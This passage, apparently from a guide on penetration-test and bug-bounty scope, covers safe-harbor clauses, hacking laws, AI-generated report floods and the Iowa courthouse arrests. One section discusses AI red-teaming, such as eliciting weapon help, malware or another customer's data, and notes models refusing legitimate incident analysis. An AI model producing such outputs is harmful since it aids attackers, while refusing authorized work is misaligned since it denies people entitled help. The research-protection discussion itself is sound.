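- The program's developers already pay bounties for it. Here the announcement is ambiguous. One passage makes any critical flaw eligible regardless of who owns the code, while others promise awards where no bounty exists.

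Microsoft's rule therefore limits scope by severity instead of by system. This suits a company whose services change every week, because it no longer has to keep a list of them up to date. It is harder on researchers, who may spend days on a flaw before learning whether it is critical. With a closed list, they can check whether a system qualifies before they start work.

Microsoft's Rules of Engagement for Responsible Security Research still apply. They are meant to protect customers' data and privacy, and Microsoft expects researchers to understand them before starting. The rules matter more now because researchers who have to demonstrate critical impact have a reason to push further into a live service. Apple's bounty program has flags that let researchers demonstrate a vulnerability objectively. Similar flags on a live service could let them prove access without opening a customer's files.

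The change also applies only to online services, so it doesn't by itself extend to a flaw that affects only Windows on someone's own computer. Paying for flaws in a supplier's code doesn't authorize anyone to attack the supplier's live systems. In the year before the announcement, Microsoft had already awarded more than $17 million through its bounty program and a live hacking event. Because those awards came before the scope was widened, they don't measure what researchers have found under the wider scope.

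### Federal agencies widen their policies in stages

US federal agencies had to widen the scope of their disclosure programs over two years. On September 2, 2020, CISA (2020) issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which required civilian executive branch agencies to publish disclosure policies for their internet-accessible systems. The White House budget office issued a memorandum on the same subject that day. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity Recent Policy and Guidance on Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2020) lists the requirements of both documents and is the source for the deadlines below. The minimum of one system in the first policy comes from CISA's template.

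| Deadline | What each agency had to do |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2021 | Publish a policy covering at least one live system |
| April 1, 2021 | Plan how the policy would come to cover all of its IT systems |
| May 30, 2021 | Add at least one internet-accessible system |
| June 1, 2021 | Start quarterly reports on submissions and what happened to them |
| September 2, 2022 | Cover every internet-accessible system |

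An agency could thus start with one system and learn to handle reports before adding the rest to the scope. CISA's template also required any internet-accessible system launched after the policy's publication to be in scope, so an agency could not add to its backlog of excluded systems while working through it.

The final deadline probably mattered more than the gradual steps. Security Magazine reported that a draft of the directive would have required agencies to add at least one system every 90 days until all systems were in scope. At that minimum pace, an agency with forty systems would add about eight in two years and reach the deadline with most of them still out of scope.

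Even at the last stage, the agency must leave out any system run by a supplier that won't authorize testing. "Every internet-accessible system" therefore means every one that the agency can lawfully open to outside testers. The deadline also doesn't cover systems that can't be reached from the internet, though the memorandum called for plans that included them.

The directive was still in force in July 2026, when CISA and its partners described it as a current requirement in their guide for software makers and online service providers. The guide recommends setting the widest scope possible. It calls limits on which internet addresses researchers may test "arbitrary boundaries" because they do not constrain attackers. It also recommends allowing a wide range of realistic methods, yet it suggests banning password guessing and social engineering, which real attackers use. Those bans are still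 reasonable for a program open to anyone, and a client that wants those methods tested can hire a red team.

CISA runs a platform that receives and reviews vulnerability reports for federal agencies. In 2023 it handled 7,058 submissions for 51 agencies, according to The Record. About 15 percent (1,094) were valid, and agencies fixed 872 vulnerabilities. That is a good result for disclosure policies that promise no payment. But the totals don't separate systems that agencies opened early from those they added only because they had to, so the figures don't show how many flaws a narrower scope would have missed.

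The low share of valid reports also means that an open program creates a lot of screening work. CISA does much of that work for agencies on the platform, but a small company has to read the invalid 85 percent itself. It can at least put off fixing minor flaws, following CISA (2026), which now requires federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly while deferring work on lower-risk ones.

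### How many programs have an open scope

Microsoft's rule is unusual. The *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) by pwnkit, which makes an AI testing tool, found that only 56 of 590 programs on HackerOne, or 9.5 percent, declared an open scope. On May 6, 2026, pwnkit used a researcher's account to download each program's settings, list of systems and policy text. The sample included 292 programs that paid bounties and 298 disclosure policies that didn't.

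The figure is a rough guide at best. It covers only the programs one account could see, and a researcher with other invitations might see different ones. "Open scope" is a setting in each program's record that pwnkit doesn't define. A client might leave it off despite listing generous wildcards, or turn it on and still exclude dozens of kinds of flaw. The count also treats a program for one website the same as one for a multinational company. Pwnkit keeps its raw data private but collected it through HackerOne's public API, so anyone with a researcher's account could run a similar count.

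In the same audit, 23 of the 292 paid programs had no usable systems in the structured list that HackerOne supplies to software, and for 17 of those the list was empty. The actual limits were in the policy text, which software would probably miss. An automated tester might skip these clients, or it might guess at the scope and attack the wrong machine. Clients should make sure that the list and the text match.

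### The flood of AI-generated reports

Clients worried about worthless reports long before AI could write them. When Apple started its bounty program in 2016, it invited only a small group of researchers. Fortune (2016) reported that other companies had told Apple they would start this way if they could do it again. Security analyst Rich Mogull said at the time that the restriction would save Apple from a deluge of "low-value" reports.

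Programs across the industry now receive large numbers of poor reports. In 2026 GitHub described a sharp increase in reports with no working demonstration, attacks that fail under scrutiny, and findings already on its published list of exclusions. It also said some programs had shut down. One was the bounty program of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, which pwnkit says closed after receiving too many AI-generated reports. Some of those reports described functions that didn't exist in curl's code.

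GitHub now requires reports to include a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and reports in excluded categories can damage the sender's standing on HackerOne. GitHub allows researchers to use AI if they check its output. Apple asks for a working exploit and advises against lengthy AI-generated descriptions. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* allow it to remove researchers who repeatedly send false or ineligible reports, including AI-generated ones that no human has validated.

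Some clients restrict which tools researchers may use. By pwnkit's count, 131 of the 590 programs banned automated testing, 198 discouraged or limited it, 259 didn't mention it and two explicitly allowed it. The company sorted the policies by searching for words such as "scanner" and "prohibited", so it may have misread some of them. It also sells a product whose market depends on these rules. Even so, many programs clearly discourage or restrict automation. A ban on automated testing limits how researchers may search as well as what they may send.

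HackerOne added penalties for AI misuse in May 2026. According to pwnkit, the first case brings a final warning, the second a 12-month suspension and the third a permanent ban. Out-of-scope reports can count as misuse, so an unclear scope can now lead to a researcher losing access to the whole platform.

Covering fewer systems in response to these problems reduces review work, but it also reduces the number of valid flaws reported. Consider a company with twenty systems that receives 200 reports a month, of which 30 (15%) are valid, close to the share on CISA's platform in 2023. If a full review takes an hour per report, reviewers spend 200 hours a month. If reports are spread evenly across systems, removing ten systems from the program saves at most 100 hours a month, and the company stops hearing about 15 valid flaws a month.

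Now suppose the company keeps all twenty systems and requires a working demonstration. If 120 of the invalid reports and three of the valid ones arrive without one, a reviewer can dismiss each in five minutes. The total falls to about 87 hours, and the company loses three valid flaws instead of 15. This result depends on invented numbers. If AI tools produce fake demonstrations that take an hour to disprove, most of the saving disappears.

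One advantage of a short list of in-scope systems is that anyone can check an address against it in a few seconds, whereas judging a demonstration takes skill. A client with no security staff therefore has a good reason to start with a few systems, as federal agencies were allowed to do. For a company that already employs reviewers, a flood of reports is a better reason to require proof than to exclude systems from scope.

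### Limits on who may report, and how often

GitHub and Apple also limited the flow of reports. GitHub (2026) announced in July that researchers without a strong enough record on HackerOne would get a limited number of submissions while they built up their record. Newcomers can make up to four initial submissions. GitHub also made its invitation-only program for proven researchers permanent and widened the pay gap between it and the public program. The Hacker News calculated in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) that public rewards fell by at least half at every severity level.

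GitHub's public program now pays $10,000 for a critical flaw, and its private program pays at least $30,000. One critical finding is enough to qualify for the private program, so a talented newcomer can move up quickly, but that first finding earns at most a third of what an established researcher would get for it. GitHub is paying for a researcher's reliability as well as the flaw, which is reasonable when unreliable reports are expensive. The pay gap may also lead some newcomers to take their first serious finding elsewhere.

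Apple limited the number of new reports that a researcher can have open at once. In a statement to the Financial Times, Apple cited the growing volume of AI-generated submissions and said researchers could easily request a higher limit, 9to5Mac reported. Bynario, a security startup, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). It had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026 when it hit the limit, which prevented it from reporting an exploit that might give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing its submissions after the Financial Times took up the story.

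Apple had not finished that review, so it was unclear how serious the other bugs were. The case still shows the weakness of a numerical cap, which applies equally to a fabricated report and a working attack on a Mac. It also shows why clients shouldn't assume that AI-generated reports are false.

The effect of a cap on pending reports depends heavily on how fast the client processes them. Wordfence's standard researchers can have ten paid reports awaiting review. At seven business days per batch of ten, fifty reports would take seven weeks, but at 90 days per batch they would take 450 days. Wordfence frees a place as soon as it has validated a report, without waiting for the fix. This is better than waiting because a researcher shouldn't have to hold back a new flaw while the client repairs an old one.

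None of these measures requires a program to narrow what researchers may test. GitHub's July changes didn't alter which systems researchers may examine. Apple had expanded its research categories and doubled its top award to $2 million before it introduced the cap. Wordfence is the exception, because its tiers affect both how many reports a person may have pending and which plugins qualify for payment.

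The online shop can keep these decisions apart by writing a separate rule for each:

| Decision | The shop's rule |
|---|---|
| What researchers may test | Every system the shop owns, but not the payment provider |
| What methods they may use | No flooding, no deceiving staff, and no more access than they need to prove the flaw |
| What they may report | Any flaw with a working demonstration |
| What the shop pays for | Flaws in the website that expose customer data or let someone steal money |
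| How many reports they may send | Five awaiting review at a time, with no limit for flaws that expose customer data |

The exception in the last row needs a safeguard, because people who send worthless reports will be tempted to claim it. The shop could withdraw it from anyone who misuses it twice. Everyone else should be able to report an exposed customer list the day they find it, even with five lesser reports still in the queue.

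## Legal permission and safe-harbor terms

A client's published rules set out which reports it will accept and pay for, and they can also authorize access that would otherwise be a crime. To reassure researchers, many clients add a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who act in good faith and meet stated conditions. The largest gaps in these promises concern systems that the client has excluded or does not own.

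### The same act as a test or a crime

Suppose two people guess the password to the shop's old test server and open the customer list. One works for a firm whose contract covers the server, and the other is a curious stranger. Only the first is authorized, even if both typed the same commands.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the authorization they have. The second provision matters to testers with a limited scope, who may be authorized to attack a shop's website but not to continue from there to the test server. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) separately restricts bypassing the technical measures that protect software, which researchers sometimes have to do to study a product.

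Liability under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on whether access was authorized. In July 2026 a London court sentenced two young men to five and a half years each for a 2024 attack on Transport for London, which cost the agency an estimated £29 million in damage and £10 million in lost income. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the charge came under the act's most serious section, which covers unauthorized acts that cause or risk serious damage, if the person intended that damage or was reckless about it. A red team hired by the agency could lawfully have broken into the same network if it stayed within its rules of engagement.

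Neither statute has a general exception for good intentions, and using software to do the work doesn't remove the need for permission. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity, an AI company, had accessed Amazon's servers when customers sent Perplexity's AI browser there. The court reasoned that the customer who directs an AI agent is the one who accesses the site. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter, points out that the ruling leaves responsibility with the person who runs the tool. A bounty researcher whose AI agent accesses an excluded server therefore can't expect to blame the agent. The court limited its ruling to the CFAA and the similar California law.

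### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors that they "should decline prosecution" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the conduct was good-faith security research. It defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that type of system or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it would not qualify.

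Leonard Bailey, a Justice Department lawyer who helped bring about the policy, said in 2026 that the department had never been interested in prosecuting such research. If so, the policy mainly put existing practice in writing. A written policy is still useful to a researcher deciding whether to report a flaw, but much of the remaining danger comes from people the policy doesn't bind.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) also allows private lawsuits, so companies can bring claims themselves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) notes that security researchers have already faced claims under the act. State prosecutors enforce their own laws, such as section 502(c) of California's penal code, and don't take instructions from the Justice Department.

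The policy is also weaker than a law. disclose.io, a project that promotes protection for security researchers, notes in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) that the policy includes a disclaimer that nobody may rely on it to create a legal right. If a prosecutor charged a researcher anyway, the researcher could not demand that a judge enforce the policy. A future administration could also withdraw or narrow it without Congress's approval.

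The DMCA has an exemption for good-faith security research, but the exemption explicitly provides no defense under other laws, including the CFAA. It has to be renewed every three years. Four groups of petitioners asked for renewal in 2026, and *Policy Pulse* reported in September that nobody had filed an objection, so renewal looked likely.

### New protections in Britain and Latvia

Britain has promised researchers a defense in law, which would bind courts in a way that the American policy does not. In December 2025 Security Minister Dan Jarvis pledged to protect researchers who meet certain safeguards, and in May 2026 the government announced plans to change the Computer Misuse Act. The details disappointed many of the people who had campaigned for reform. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, sources who had seen or heard the proposals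 described these limits:

- The defense would apply only to scanning systems that face the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they couldn't confirm that it was real.
- They would have to do the work themselves, without directing others to do it.
- They would have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council.

Officials reportedly said that only about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people who work in the sector hold that accreditation. The rule about stopping would cause trouble even for those 300, because a researcher who stopped at the first sign of a flaw could not, for example, produce the working demonstration that GitHub requires. The government reasonably worries that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover, but it could address this by basing the defense on how the researcher behaved, as the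 Justice Department's definition does, instead of requiring a particular certificate.

For now, a researcher in Britain needs the owner's permission. The Home Office said in May that it was still refining the proposal. The wider reform would also create Cybercrime Risk Orders, which could restrict people the authorities consider a cyber threat before there is enough evidence to prosecute them. Poireault reported that the orders were due in late 2027 or early 2028. Members of the House of Lords from several parties proposed amending a separate cybersecurity bill to make the government report within 12 months on whether good-faith researchers need a statutory defense. A Lords committee had not reached the amendment by September 3, and the bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, according to Martin (2026), in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers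 warn*.

Latvia's Ministry of Defense published draft legislation in July 2026 that would let researchers test the systems of important service providers and critical infrastructure operators without asking first, as long as they did only what was necessary to find, verify and report a flaw. An organization that received a report would have to fix the flaw and notify the authorities. According to the ministry's explanatory note, organizations could not use restrictive program terms to narrow researchers' rights. If the draft became law in that form, a hospital or power company could no longer prevent researchers from reporting a flaw by leaving the affected system out of its program's scope.

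However, a serious weakness of the draft is that researchers would lose protection if their work overburdened the system or endangered its security, even unintentionally. *Policy Pulse* objects that a careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile system crashed. The explanatory note also forbids using a flaw to check its impact. The draft leaves Latvia's criminal law unchanged and relies on the note's argument that permitted research would not be a crime. Prosecutors and courts would not have to accept that argument. Public consultation ran until August 28.

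The British industry groups that want reform say Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium already have less restrictive laws and have reported no difficulty prosecuting criminals as a result. The groups have an interest in the outcome, but their point directly answers the government's main objection.

### The Iowa courthouse case

Even a signed contract may not settle who had the right to give permission. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. The chief justice later said the aim was to protect the courts' highly sensitive data. Two Coalfire testers, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, carried out the physical tests. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the client authorized physical tests at five locations and specifically asked them to focus on covert entry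 after hours. They say they got into every building, often by trivial means. At the Judicial Branch's own building, a state trooper met them, checked their authorization and let them continue.

After midnight on September 11, the testers found an unlocked door at the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. They closed it, then got past it again to document its weaknesses, and an alarm went off. They continued testing while they waited for a response. Six deputies and officers arrived, verified who had hired the testers and told them they were free to go. The testers stayed to answer questions and share security advice.

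Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. He spent less than a minute with the testers before deciding to jail them, according to their lawyer in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). Leonard maintained that he controlled the courthouse and only he could authorize such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat*. His complaint accused them of possession of burglary tools and third-degree burglary, a felony with a sentence of up to five years. The testers say they faced up to seven years in all, that the sheriff didn't tell the magistrate who had hired them, and that their bond was ten times the normal amount.

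The state court officials hired an outside law firm to investigate. According to the Associated Press (2019), the firm found ambiguous contract language, misunderstandings over whether the contract allowed physical tests after business hours, and inadequate supervision of the testing. The firm found no deception or ill intent by the court administrators or Coalfire. It considered the greatest problem to be a failure to take into account the counties, which provide security for their courthouses.

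The investigators also looked at who could give permission. The state courts appeared to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw, such as courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but it was unclear whether that authority extended to the rest of the building. This mattered because the testers could not easily reach a courtroom at night without going through a door and a hallway that the county might be responsible for protecting.

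Prosecutors reduced the charges to misdemeanors and later dropped them. The testers sued, and on January 21, 2026, the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000 to settle the case. De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized. It supports their claim that the arrest was wrongful, but it is not a court ruling and did not decide whether the Judicial Branch could authorize entry to the whole courthouse. Leonard continued to insist that the testers had acted illegally.

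### Permission from the right person

The Iowa contract had two separate problems. It left doubt about the hours when testers could enter, which a sentence reading "testers may enter at 1 a.m." would have removed. The sheriff could still have objected that the courts had no right to authorize entry to a county building.

A client can authorize testing only on what it controls, which is why the online shop can't authorize an attack on its payment provider. Permission is harder to get for a shared building or network, because each organization that controls part of it has to agree to the part of the test that affects that organization. If the shop rents an office in a larger building, it can let testers pick the lock on its own door, but it probably needs the landlord's consent before they pick the lobby lock.

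Secrecy contributed to the problem in Iowa. Diaz says the client didn't tell law enforcement about the test so that the results would be valid. That was reasonable, since deputies respond differently when they have been warned. The courts could still have asked one county official with authority over the building to approve the test and keep it secret, much as a bank's small control team does during a red team test.

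The chief justice responded in October 2019 with new rules. A lawyer had to review every testing contract, and the court administrator had to approve each one personally, with input from sheriffs and building security. Those steps directly address what went wrong. The chief justice also banned physical break-ins at courthouses and any entry by testers outside business hours. This goes too far, because burglars prefer an empty building and the courts can no longer find out what a burglar would encounter in one.

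Testers should also agree with the client beforehand on what it will do if someone challenges them. Diaz says that after the arrests, the Judicial Branch hired lawyers and did its best to distance itself from the two men. A contract could name someone with authority who will answer the phone at any hour of the test, and require the client to confirm its permission in writing to police and prosecutors the next morning.

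### The clauses of a safe harbor

Bounty researchers have no contract of this kind, so they rely on a safe harbor for some of the protection it would provide. Three widely visible safe-harbor texts make similar commitments in different words. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* is enabled by default for new programs on the company's platform. disclose.io offers *Safe Harbor* as a free clause that any organization can add to its policy. GitHub wrote its own terms.

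| Clause | HackerOne | disclose.io | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Good-faith security research is authorized | Research under the policy is authorized under any applicable anti-hacking law | Research consistent with the policy is authorized under the CFAA, the DMCA and similar laws |
| Terms of service | Waives restrictions that conflict with the good-faith standard | Waives restrictions that interfere with research, on a limited basis | Waives restrictions that conflict with research the program allows |
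| Violations | Protects people who made a good-faith effort to follow the guidelines | Protects "accidental, good-faith violations" | Protects "accidental or good faith violations" |
| If someone else takes legal action | Will make known that the research was in good faith | Will make known that the researcher complied with the policy | Will do the same, unless the violation was intentional or in bad faith |
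| Who judges good faith | Neither side alone, according to HackerOne's guidance | Not stated | GitHub alone |

The authorization clause is the most valuable because a prosecutor will struggle to prove that access was unauthorized if the owner has authorized it in writing. A promise not to sue binds only the client, so a prosecutor can ignore it. GitHub names the statutes, which should reassure an American researcher. The broader wording from disclose.io is better for a small company that receives reports from many countries and doesn't know all their laws.

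The waiver addresses conflicts between the client's terms of service and its bounty program. For example, a shop's terms might forbid customers to open false accounts, while its program encourages researchers to open two accounts and check whether they can view one account's orders from the other. Without a waiver, a researcher could follow the program's rules and still breach the terms of service.

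Safe-harbor terms can differ on whether they cover deliberate violations. Suppose GitHub allows researchers to view one record to prove a flaw, and someone deliberately opens a second because the first might have been test data. The disclose.io text would not cover this, because it requires a violation to be both accidental and in good faith. GitHub's terms might, because they require only one of the two. But GitHub offers to speak up for researchers in lawsuits brought by others only if they committed no intentional violation, so this researcher might be protected from legal action by GitHub but lack its support if someone else sued.

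All three texts offer researchers only modest help against claims by third parties. None of the organizations offers to pay for a lawyer, and GitHub expressly declines to defend or compensate researchers. GitHub will not give a researcher's name to an affected company without the researcher's written permission. Before sharing even the anonymous content of a report, it asks the company to promise in writing not to sue or call the police over it. GitHub warns that a court could still force it to hand over information. Even a promise to speak up for researchers has some value. In Iowa, the first weeks might have gone differently if the client had promptly stated in public that it had hired the testers.

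The term in the last row of the table can determine whether the other terms offer any protection. GitHub reserves "the sole right" to determine whether a violation was accidental or in good faith. If it wanted to take action against a researcher, it would also decide whether its own promise prevented it from doing so. HackerOne advises against this in its guidance. It tells both sides to seek agreement and, if they can't agree, to look to common practice. It also holds that a client may not later withdraw protection for work that already qualified. These principles are better, but they appear in HackerOne's explanation and not in the statement itself, and HackerOne names no one to resolve a disagreement. A client could go further by naming an outside arbitrator.

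Clients sometimes alter the standard text in ways that are easy to miss. HackerOne's definition covers research designed to avoid harm to "individuals or the public". IBM's version (2025) adds IBM to that list, then lists further requirements. Avoiding damage to the company's systems is a fair condition, but a researcher might reasonably ask whether embarrassing the company would also count as harm.

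A safe harbor also helps the client. Some privacy laws distinguish between authorized and unauthorized access, and HackerOne suggests that a clear safe-harbor statement may help a company show that there was no reportable breach when a researcher saw customer data. This gives the client's lawyer a reason to support the clause apart from protecting researchers.

### Work on excluded systems

A researcher who deliberately tests a system the client has put off limits should not count on HackerOne's safe harbor. HackerOne says that adopting its safe harbor statement does not change a program's scope. The statement's opening sentence treats all good-faith research as authorized, without mentioning scope. But the promises not to sue or report researchers apply to research done with "a good faith effort to comply with our program guidelines," and the protection for bypassing technical measures covers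 only applications in scope.

Suppose the shop adopts HackerOne's text. The result depends on how the researcher came to be on the excluded system:

- The shop allows unpaid research on its test server. The researcher is protected.
- The shop forbids tests on the server, but a researcher mistypes an address and reaches it, then stops and reports the mistake. The researcher is probably protected, having tried to follow the rules.
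- A researcher reads the exclusion, believes the server is dangerous and logs in anyway. This may fit HackerOne's definition of good-faith research, but it is hard to describe as an effort to comply with the guidelines. The researcher is probably not protected.
- The shop's rules don't mention the server. If they authorize only listed systems, the third case applies. If they are unclear, the researcher should ask first, as all three organizations advise.
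- The researcher attacks the payment provider. The shop's promise gives no protection against the provider, which never agreed to it.

GitHub's wording is slightly more permissive in the third case, because a deliberate test done for good reasons could count as a "good faith violation." GitHub alone decides whether it does, so relying on this is risky. GitHub treats advance contact as a significant factor in its decision, so asking first helps.

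Excluding a system from scope removes legal protection from well-meaning researchers but does nothing to stop a thief. If a shop excludes its test server only because it doesn't want to pay for reports, it should say that research there is unpaid but authorized. If the server is too fragile to test, the shop can forbid testing and promise not to take legal action against anyone who notices a flaw there by accident, stops and reports it.

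### Protection for AI research

Researchers who test AI systems face a further problem, because simply typing a request into a chatbot may be prohibited. To learn whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which the developer's usage policy probably forbids. Breaking that policy also breaks the terms of service, so the developer can close the account or sue.

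In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues proposed that AI developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, resembles the clauses above but covers attempts to draw out any behavior the usage policy prohibits, as well as research into conventional security flaws. The second, which they call a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Researchers would still have to leave out-of-scope systems alone, report flaws promptly and avoid other people's data. Longpre and colleagues insisted that the developer should not be the sole judge of good faith.

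The second promise matters because a developer can easily ban an account, whereas a lawsuit is slow and public. A banned researcher may also be unable to use the same model for unrelated work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have reportedly suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney suspended several accounts belonging to an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

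"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compared the policies of seven AI developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties, and some had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. The paper found an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three companies, OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Cohere permitted adversarial attacks on its system but did not explicitly promise legal protection, according to a summary of the paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

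Their evidence on how much research these policies prevented is weaker. It comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who gave up before starting, so they probably understate the problem. But they also report that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, so the written terms may have been harsher than daily practice.

One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The paper answers this well for the legal promise. A court or company would apply the promise afterward, based on what the person actually did, and someone who misused the results would not qualify. The answer is weaker for account access, because a developer has to decide whether to block someone while the requests are still arriving. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and suggests two ways around it. Universities or nonprofits could approve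 researchers in advance and take responsibility for their access, or developers could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Advance approval is more reliable for a long project but favors people with institutional connections. An appeal is open to everyone but may come too late for a study with a deadline.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research." The final paper welcomed this but considered the boundaries still unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

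On January 20, 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text for work that may not count as conventional security research, such as attempts to bypass a model's safety rules or produce unintended outputs (HackerOne, 2026). Clients that adopt it promise to treat such research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if others pursue claims against them. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026). The safe harbor therefore covers research that the policy may not, although a private company cannot bind prosecutors.

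The announced promises don't include keeping researchers' accounts open. An exemption from the terms of service may remove the stated reason for a ban, but it is weaker than the commitment Longpre and colleagues wanted, which included an appeals process and reinstatement.

The text also applies only to AI systems that the client owns or controls. This limit mainly affects companies that rent a model from another developer. Suppose the shop adds a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The shop can authorize attempts to make the chatbot reveal another customer's order. But if a researcher gets the underlying model to write malware, the model's developer may treat this as a serious breach of its usage policy and suspend the shop's account. Before inviting this kind of research, the shop should ask the developer for permission, just as it would ask the payment provider.

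HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the AI safe harbor. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but doesn't say it adopted the safe harbor, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Johnson's request for comment. Clients have to turn on the AI text, whereas new programs get the Gold Standard unless they opt out. Once a client has adopted the AI text, a badge appears on the program's page and only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. A researcher should check the program's page for the badge before starting work.

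Developers also continued to set their own terms. According to Johnson, Anthropic's disclosure policy in January 2026 defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and allowed only the minimum action needed to prove one. That limit is sensible for someone breaking into a database but fits less well with research on a model's behavior, where one bad answer may prove little and a researcher may need thousands of attempts to show how often it happens.

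### State AI laws and the tools researchers use

In August 2026 disclose.io reviewed ten bills on advanced AI in seven American states and found that none contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an AI model. None would make a researcher liable for anything, either. Those in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had become law. They require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which in most cases include cyberattacks.

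Connecticut's law comes closest to a safe harbor for authorized testing. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system, so a test that stays within the owner's permission is not a cyberattack, even if an AI agent carries it out. Michigan's bill refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not distinguish authorized from unauthorized access, so its wording covers hired testers as well as criminals.

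Both approaches limit their duties to disasters that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No ordinary penetration test would come close to that. disclose.io is concerned about how developers will comply. A model often can't distinguish a hired tester's request to probe a server from a thief's, so a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks gives developers one more reason to have their models refuse both. disclose.io labels this an inference, and no statute requires such refusals. The problem predates most of the laws, however. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, commercial models' safeguards blocked its first attempts at analysis, and its staff had to use an openly available model on their own machines.

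disclose.io wants each law to state that developers need not restrict the use of their models for good-faith research on systems that the user has permission to test. Such a sentence would cost little and might make a cautious company lawyer less inclined to block everything. It would not authorize the test itself. A tester who relies on a commercial AI model now needs the system owner's permission to attack the target and, in practice, the AI developer's permission to use the model for the attack.

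## Handling findings and actions outside the agreed scope

Testers often notice flaws in systems they aren't allowed to test. Suppose an online shop has excluded its old test server from a penetration test, but the testers find a settings file on the website that contains the server's address and a password for its database. The file is in scope but the server isn't, so the testers have to decide what to do with the password, and the shop has to decide how to respond to the finding.

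### What a contracted tester should do

The testers should not try the password, even once. A login would show whether it works, but it would also be unauthorized access. They should instead:

1. Stop where the limit begins, which here means leaving the password unused.
2. Record what they have already seen, with the time and a screenshot that hides most of the password, and send nothing to the server.
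3. Tell the contact named in the rules of engagement the same day, or phone at once if an intruder could already be using the flaw.
4. Ask for a written extension that names the server, the permitted methods and the dates, signed by someone entitled to authorize access.
5. Put the finding in the report whatever the answer, labeled as an untested observation.

Out-of-scope findings and actions are easier to handle if both sides have planned for them. *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* advises testers to ask, before the test starts, whom to contact first if the work seems to be going beyond its scope. If it is unclear whether a flaw is in scope, testers can ask whether the client is responsible for patching it, though the essay says this isn't a satisfying answer. It also quotes the tester Jake Williams, who reports every issue he finds, in scope or not, because clients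 benefit from knowing.

The entry in the shop's report might read: "A file on the website contains a password for the test server's database. We did not use it, so we do not know whether it works. The client declined to extend the test." The shop can change the password without knowing whether it works.

If the password had opened the payment provider's system, the shop's signature would not be enough to extend the scope. The shop should pass the finding to the provider that day and let the provider decide whether it wants a test. Testers who cross a limit by mistake should report it just as quickly, with addresses and times, so that the system's owner can tell their traffic from a real intruder's.

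### What a bounty researcher should do

A bounty researcher who finds the same file has no contract to extend and usually nobody to phone, but should still stop and record the finding first. The researcher should then check whether the program's terms forbid testing the server or only exclude it from rewards. If the terms are unclear, the researcher should ask before doing anything more.

The researcher can next check the client's vulnerability disclosure policy, since the client may accept reports there that it rejects under its bounty program. The chip maker AMD has both kinds of program but pays no bounty for reports sent through its disclosure program. That route suits a researcher who mainly wants the flaw fixed.

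If the flaw is in a supplier's product, only the supplier can fix it for everyone. A researcher who can't find the owner or gets no answer can report the flaw to a national coordinator, a public body such as CISA that passes reports to the organizations responsible. A coordinator may also be the best first contact when one flaw affects dozens of companies.

Publication is the last step, but researchers should read the rules about it before submitting anything, because joining a program may commit them to limits on publication that continue after the client rejects the report. A researcher who deliberately tested a forbidden system also probably can't rely on the client's safe harbor, however useful the finding.

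### What the client has to decide

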